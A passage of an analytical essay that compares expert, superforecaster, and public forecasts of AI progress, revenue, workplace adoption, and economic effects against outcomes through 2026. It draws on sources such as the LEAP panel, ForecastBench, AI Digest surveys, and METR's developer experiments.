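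The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. A new carbon capture plant requires money, a site and years of construction, whereas an AI laboratory can raise a benchmark score by releasing a better model.

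In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own fields, and not just that they knew more about language models. The two explanations are hard to separate because each field had only a few questions and a different group of experts.

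### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' figures were 9% and 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. It would be very useful if the groups' accuracy on the short-run questions could show which one to believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast the past three years well were neither more nor less worried about the rest of the century. This may be because short-run and long-run questions require different skills. It may also be because 38 questions, most of them not about AI, are too few to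 identify the best forecasters reliably.

The tournament also measured how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, and this measure of skill showed a clearer pattern. Those who did best on it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. But nobody will know for decades whether being good at predicting other people's forecasts is a sign of being good at predicting actual events.

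Participants also seem not to have fully worked out their longer forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. During the tournament, they had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The definitions differ, but Hadshar describes the participants' views as apparently inconsistent. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070.

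One of the open questions, which should be more informative about the near term, is when a single AI system will be able to do four things: reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The AI experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts gave about a 5% chance of such a system by 2029, and the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2035. If one appears before the end of the decade, the superforecasters will have made another large error, this time about a system with several abilities instead of a score on one test.

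## Panels that forecast one or two years ahead

Most questions from the 2022 tournament are still open, but the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, gets some results sooner. Since June 2025 the institute has asked the same people five or six questions nearly every month, and the earliest deadlines fell at the end of 2025. AI Digest runs a yearly survey, mostly about what will happen by the following December.

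### Who sits on LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds of questions, which the institute calls waves. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute looked for people a policymaker would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, staff who had worked on leading models, and analysts at think tanks. It also asks 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public the same questions, and weights the public's answers to match the population by age, income, party and other traits.

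Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. It awards accuracy prizes using scoring rules of the same kind as the Brier score. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The people who joined differ somewhat from those the institute hoped to represent. About 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement, twice the share among those invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, which made little difference to the results. But weighting can't correct the results if the few laboratory employees who joined think differently from their colleagues who didn't.

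Murphy and colleagues found that the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, even though economists have a reputation for doubting that AI will advance quickly and employees of AI companies for expecting it to. Few of the differences between the four groups were statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected much less. The median expert predicted a best score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%.

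Individual experts disagreed far more than these medians suggest. Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in the forecasts from LEAP's first three waves into each expert's own uncertainty, which accounted for 49%, and disagreement among experts, which accounted for 51%. The split would be about the same if one expert predicted a score of 20%, another predicted 40%, and each gave her estimate a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own uncertainty would have a variance of 10², or 100, and disagreement would add another 100 because both estimates are 10 points from their average of 30%.

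### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently discovers cancer cures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, plan and book a family holiday, and make a three-minute song as good as a record company's. But it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and household robots load dishwashers only in some homes and more slowly than most people.

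One reader objected that this "slow" scenario was very ambitious, and that the institute had offered no option for someone who expected AI to stall. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so a person who expected AI to stall could choose "slow". He added that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree this much about what AI can do now can choose the same scenario for 2030 while expecting quite different amounts of progress.

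By late 2026, AI systems had surpassed the slow scenario in at least one respect. They had produced new results on well-known problems in mathematics, which in that scenario they would do rarely, if at all. It is less clear whether household robots had reached the level described in the scenario.

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which left 49% for the moderate one. The first report described the 23% and 28% as the average expert's probabilities that those scenarios would match the world most closely, but the institute had not asked for such probabilities.

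An imaginary panelist, Priya, is certain that progress will be uneven and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so she answers 23%. Another, Tom, thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. He may also answer 23%, the probability-weighted average of his two outcomes, or he may answer 0%, the more likely outcome. Their answers could therefore be identical even though Priya thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" and Tom thinks there is nearly a one-in-four chance.

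The institute asked the question this way because nobody can measure whether the world resembles a written description, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them. The author who replied to the criticism at first defended calling the answers probabilities, but by early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

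If panelists answer as Tom did the first time, by averaging over what might happen, the 23% can still be read as the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". This is a much weaker claim than a 23% chance that AI will be doing everything in the description.

The error also affects the report's finding that experts expect less progress than the heads of AI companies do. Murphy and colleagues supported that finding by contrasting the 23% with company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Answers to a later question about AGI still support the finding without the 23%.

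The institute asked that question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the result is far from what the company leaders predicted.

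The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first, so researchers could see whether individuals had changed their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys could not do well. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, average ratings rose slightly over about nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

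### LEAP's forecasts and the results so far

Four of LEAP's forecasts about capability are already worth comparing with results.

| Question | When asked | Expert median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
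| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Year when AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Published February 2026 | 2030 | Probably level by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests systems on difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

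A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. GPT-5.2 therefore scored five times as high as any of them, but solved only two more problems than they had as a group.

The small set also makes the score a poor measure of ability. If the 15 problems were a random sample from a large collection, a system that solved five might solve anywhere from about 15% to 58% of the collection. Todd, a LEAP panelist, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The forecast was too low on either figure, because the question is about the best score, which later failures can't reduce. But it is harder to say how much the experts underestimated AI's programming ability.

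The FrontierMath result is based on hundreds of problems, so luck is a less likely explanation. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% expected 90% or more. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, little more than a year after the forecasts.

The time horizon forecasts came later and were closer. The experts' median forecast for the longest task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few panelists may have known this when they answered.

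The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Most of that growth appeared on METR's chart within three weeks. The experts' median will be slightly too high if nothing longer appears by 31 December, but progress would have to stop for more than seven months for that to happen. Todd predicted six hours and wrote in late October that this seemed on track.

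The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. They gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030. Going from their median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 takes one and a quarter doublings, or one doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. The two medians therefore imply that progress would suddenly become about four or five times slower after 2026. Superforecasters chose 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. This is one of the few LEAP questions on which they expected faster progress than the experts did. The public's median was 2037.

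The experts may have had a reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power. They may also have answered the two questions without checking whether the dates were consistent.

All of these comparisons are biased towards finding that the panel expected too little. A forecast of the highest score by 2030 can prove too low as soon as a system exceeds it, but it can't prove too high until the end of 2030, so the forecasts that can be judged early are mostly those that AI has already beaten. The FrontierMath forecast was too low whatever happens next, but the share of early misses is weak evidence of how LEAP's other forecasts will turn out.

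In the panel's first waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, this will have happened in 2026, 14 years before the deadline. An expert who gave 60% would have been right to consider it more likely than not, though she may have expected it to happen much later.

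### When AI would match the superforecasters

ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, tests how well AI systems predict real events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and similar websites, and include one-off events that call for more judgment. The institute compares the systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best system tested was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better). The superforecasters were still clearly ahead, with a score of 0.081.

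In a LEAP wave published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" of the three groups. Good Judgment, which helps the institute recruit superforecasters and sells their forecasts to clients, disliked this description. According to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many panelists who chose an early date also argued that an AI victory on this test would mean little.

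They gave several reasons in the full report but not in the blog post. AI can process large amounts of weather, sports and financial data more easily than people can. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the AI systems now answer different questions and the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. New systems also keep joining the comparison, which gives more chances for one to rank above the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each independently has a 10% chance of ranking above them by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

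Good Judgment is right that "bullish" gives the wrong impression of superforecasters who expected AI to win in, say, 2028 because they thought the test was too easy. Their reasons affect how to interpret the forecasts, but don't change the dates they predicted.

The first signs of parity didn't last. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but by April only one did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). On market questions the best AI had a Brier score of about 0.059, compared with 0.039 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

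By July the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from three companies were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, has several language models search for information, make forecasts and combine the results. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

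A result like this can't prove that the system and the superforecasters are equally good, because a real difference may be too small for the test to detect. The institute acknowledges this and several other weaknesses, including the age of the human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024 and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which do better. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction-market prices. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

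Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about copying is serious. A system that repeats the market price can score well without any forecasting ability, but it would not help a client whose question has no betting market. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should at least update the old baseline.

The LEAP question is still open because it was about when AI would beat the superforecasters, not when it would match them. If a system clearly beats them in the new round, the superforecasters' predicted date will have been about two years too late and the experts' about four.

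### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest asked people around the start of 2025 to predict AI progress by the end of that year. It recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, so the 421 participants were self-selected and probably already interested in AI. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, in most cases five years or less.

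Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years before the 50% date in the latest AI Impacts survey, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Given these views, the group seemed likely to overestimate progress.

Survey respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks: RE-Bench, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer jobs such as adding page numbers to a document. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores on three of the benchmarks.

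| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Starting score after o3 | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | unchanged | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | unchanged | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasters expected the score to rise by 27 points and it rose by 47. Some participants thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these might attract attention from people worried about cyberattacks. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Forecasters expected a score close to 90% because they thought companies cared a great deal about this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly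 once they start moving.

Some of these results are less precise than they look. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches the work of human experts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the final score of 1.13, but evaluators tested it on only five of the seven problems, and other new models might have scored higher. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by April the best OSWorld score had covered about half the distance to the median forecast. An update in July then changed most of the benchmark's tasks, so the April and December scores are not for the same test.

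The near-perfect FrontierMath median was also partly luck. The roughly one-third of people who answered before o3 was announced had a median about 30% below the final score, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it. The combined median almost exactly matched the result, but a different mix of early and late answers would have produced a worse forecast.

Their ranges are better evidence that they understood their own uncertainty. Participants could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, close to the intended 80%. But only about a third of the participants gave valid ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

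Good benchmark forecasts don't show that the participants are right about HLMI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, the accuracy of these forecasts means AI is about on track for HLMI in 2030, the group's median date. But participants who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, and the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance. The benchmark results therefore give no reason to prefer the earlier dates.

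People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may expect an AI system to solve nearly every RE-Bench problem but doubt that it could run a research project, where the goals are vague and it may take weeks to find out whether an idea works.

### OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its estimates of how dangerous its models were. At the time, OpenAI graded its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas.

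| Area | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No ruling, as OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The forecasters were on the right side of 50% for cybersecurity and autonomy but not for weapons. On the three questions with results, the median forecasts had a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, and the weapons question accounts for most of the error.

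A model could reach the high level for weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many participants concentrated on the first and doubted that a model could invent anything truly new. Epoch AI thinks they were right to doubt this but underestimated how much a model could help people with basic training. It judges that GPT-5.2 reached the high level in the second way.

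OpenAI wrote the definitions, tested its own models and decided which level they had reached, so its decisions aren't a direct measure of danger. Participants had to predict OpenAI's behaviour as well as its technology, and some expected it to understate the risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so the persuasion forecast can't be scored.

In the same survey, participants underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

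### The same benchmark, two groups

FrontierMath gives the best comparison of the two groups, although they made their forecasts at different times and for different dates. AI Digest's participants forecast a best score of 40% for the end of 2025, less than a year ahead, and the result was 40.7%. LEAP's experts answered about six months after AI Digest's participants did and forecast 75% for the end of 2030, but the best score passed that in 2026.

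A one-year forecast is usually easier than a five-year one, so this doesn't prove that the AI Digest group was better. Todd's answers allow a slightly fairer comparison. As a LEAP panelist, he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and says he was more optimistic than most, so the typical panelist probably expected less than 32%. AI Digest's participants had expected a higher score a full year earlier, with less information.

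The two groups may have started from different scores. AI Digest used OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3, while Epoch AI measured a score closer to 19% in independent tests. Anyone who started from the lower figure had reason to give a lower forecast, which could explain a few points of the difference but not an error as large as LEAP's.

One benchmark is too little evidence to conclude that enthusiasts forecast AI better than established experts do, especially since people who usually expect fast progress will do well in years when it is fast. The AI Digest participants followed the field closely, and many knew how quickly AI had beaten earlier benchmarks. The group's optimism can't be the whole explanation for its results, because its more cautious members did just as well. Among AI Futures Project staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer placed highest, at 10th out of 413. His worst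 result relative to other people was on SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress. His colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo overestimated progress on RE-Bench.

### Forecasts still open

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. It closed on 25 January. The end-of-year results will show whether the 2025 group's accuracy on benchmarks came from skill alone or partly from luck. Benchmark scores rose so quickly in 2026 that forecasters who reused their 2025 reasoning may have done badly.

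LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050, meaning one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was much less likely. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of AI causing one by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid.

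In the same wave, experts also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds, a question that is easier to check. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two leading systems, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, so the forecast remained open.

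## Predictions about adoption, revenue and jobs

Many experts who expect AI to improve quickly don't expect it to change the economy much within a few years. They predict that more people will use AI at work and that AI companies will earn more, but that economic growth and employment will stay close to their usual paths. These predictions need to be checked separately, because workers could use AI every day without getting more done, and AI companies could earn large revenues without putting many people out of work.

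### Revenue

The median forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of that year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which Epoch AI considers the survey's most striking finding.

Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, it is well above actual revenue for the year. Suppose monthly revenue rises steadily from $0.5 billion in January to $1.5 billion in December. Revenue for the year is $12 billion, but annualised revenue in December is $18 billion. A forecaster who thought the question was about the full year would have answered too low.

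This misunderstanding probably explains little of the error. Of the 33 participants who gave reasons for their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. The survey also listed past revenue in annualised form, so anyone who multiplied those figures by an expected growth rate would have reached an annualised answer anyway.

An outdated starting figure explains more of the error. The survey put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By December, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure participants saw. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion. The old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error, and the rest comes from underestimating growth, which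 was close to fivefold.

Participants were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. They gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual figure, but only 58% of those ranges did. For the survey's five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the actual result.

Forecasts for 2026 have been too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but Todd reports that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), their revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026,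 when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

AI companies' own revenue projections were also too low, even though the companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate their prospects to investors. In 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $4 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. In *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, Palazzolo and Efrati expected the company to easily beat its "base case" projection of about $2 billion for the year.

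According to Epoch AI, reports to investors suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for its revenue to grow about 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic at most four times. If OpenAI accounted for about $20 billion of the two companies' $30 billion at the start of the year, their combined revenue under these plans would reach at most about $84 billion by December. This estimate is rough because the budgets may refer to full-year revenue.

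Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks this may be too high. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing as fast as they did between January and August, they will reach about $195 billion by then.

### Use at work

The median forecasts from LEAP's expert panelists were that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the panel's results. Todd puts the actual 2025 share at 5.7%.

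The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports that 28% of workers used generative AI at work in August 2024 and that usage was fairly stable until November. But AI assisted with only about 4% of work hours that November, because most people who used it did so for a small part of the week. These figures come from a national survey that asks workers how many days they use generative AI, how long they use it on those days, and how many hours they work in total.

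LEAP's panel expected AI use to grow faster than it did, even though its forecast for 2025 looks too low. Murphy and colleagues explain that panelists saw a starting figure of 2% for late 2024. The researchers who run the survey later revised that figure to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert predicted that the share would double, to about 4%, but it rose by about 40%. On the revised figures, the forecast for 2025 was slightly below the midpoint estimate for 2024.

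The revision also reduces the growth needed to reach the 2030 forecast of 18%, from ninefold (starting at 2%) to a little over fourfold (starting at 4.1%). If the share keeps growing by about 40% a year, it will pass 18% during 2029. But growth may well slow, because the people who find AI most useful have probably adopted it already. The public's median prediction for 2030 was 10%, which would require growth of only about 12% a year from the 2025 level.

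Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) say in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that they have run the survey every quarter since August 2024, so the answer will not depend on a single survey result.

The US Census Bureau measures adoption by businesses rather than by workers. The share of firms that said they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published by the summer of 2026. A firm where one clerk uses a chatbot counts the same as one where everybody does, so this share is a poor measure of how intensively people use AI. But it grew at an annual rate of about 35%, similar to the growth in work hours spent using AI.

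Revenue has grown many times faster than either measure, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the whole world and to people using AI at home. Existing customers must also be spending much more. A programmer who switches from asking a chatbot occasional questions to running several coding agents all day may spend 20 times as much, but she still counts as one user at one firm. Revenue forecasts could therefore be far too low even though forecasts of the number of users were roughly right.

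### Whether AI saved programmers time

People may use AI for hours without working any faster. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment to test whether AI sped up 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing errors and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

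METR asked the developers how much time AI would save them, and asked economists and machine-learning experts the same question. The table shows their predictions and the actual result as the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Forecast or result | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the experiment | 76 minutes |
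| Developers' estimate after the experiment | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they and both groups of outside experts had expected it to save time. The margin of error was wide, from about 2% to 39% longer, but even the lower end contradicts the forecasts. The developers' forecasts were closer than those of either expert group, perhaps because they knew how demanding their own projects were. They had to check and correct what the AI wrote, in large codebases they already knew very well.

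The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them. It may also help explain why revenue is high despite the poor measured result, since people will keep paying for a tool they think makes them faster.

The result applies to 16 people who used early-2025 tools on familiar code. A beginner, or an expert working on unfamiliar code, might have saved a lot of time. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI, and new participants took about 4% less. Both estimates were within the margin of error of zero.

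These estimates are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and others left out tasks they particularly wanted to use it for. If AI helps most on those tasks, the estimates miss part of its benefit. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that it couldn't tell from its data by how much, and it decided to change the experiment's design. The original forecasts were clearly too high for the tools the developers used. The developers' own forecast of a 24% saving may be realistic for later tools, but the experiment can't confirm it.

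### Growth and jobs

If AI makes workers more productive, the effect should eventually appear in national statistics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. Fewer than 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted are in the final sample, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and region made little difference.

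Participants forecast the economy in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, using scenarios much like LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Participants also estimated the probability that a future panel of experts would judge each scenario the closest match to reality. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

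Yet the economists' median forecast was that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 through 2029, compared with a recent average of 2.4%. The other groups forecast 2.4% or 2.5%. These forecasts are still higher than most, since eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare them with are between 1.9% and 2.1%.

In the rapid scenario, economists expected economic growth of 3.3% a year, the public 3.5%, and AI specialists and superforecasters 3.7%. After five years at 3.3% instead of 2.5%, the economy would be about 4% larger. That would be a substantial gain, but no group forecast growth anywhere near the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

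The economists' median forecasts for other measures in 2030 were also modest:

| Measure | Overall forecast | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output per hour worked | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment at ages 20 to 24 | 9.5% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

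The overall forecasts seem low given the economists' own probabilities. Weighting the three scenario forecasts for output per hour by those probabilities (39%, 47% and 14%) gives growth of 2.4% a year, but the overall forecast was 2.0%, about the same as in the slow scenario. Similarly, the weighted figure for work hours is 12.6%, but the overall forecast was 10.1%. A weighted average of medians need not equal the overall median, so these gaps don't prove a mistake. But the economists may have thought about AI when a scenario reminded them of it and relied more on past trends when asked what they expected overall.

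The economists' forecast for work hours is also far below the 18% that LEAP's experts expected. The economists saw a higher starting figure (3.35%) than the panel did, so the starting figures can't explain the difference. By 2025 the measured share was more than halfway to the economists' forecast for 2030.

Unemployment counts only people who are looking for work, so it can stay low even if many people stop looking. Karger and colleagues so also asked about labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 61.0% by the beginning of 2030, and to 61.5% even if AI progress was slow, mostly because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario, the forecast was about 59%. The difference between the slow and rapid forecasts is about six million people, comparable to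 the sudden fall at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic but likely to last longer.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists didn't expect unemployment anywhere near that high, even if AI outperformed people at most mental and physical tasks. They expected fewer jobs for clerks and machine operators by 2030 and more for care workers and health professionals. Their rankings of occupations had no clear relationship to an established measure of how many of each job's tasks language models could speed up.

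### Why the economists expected so little

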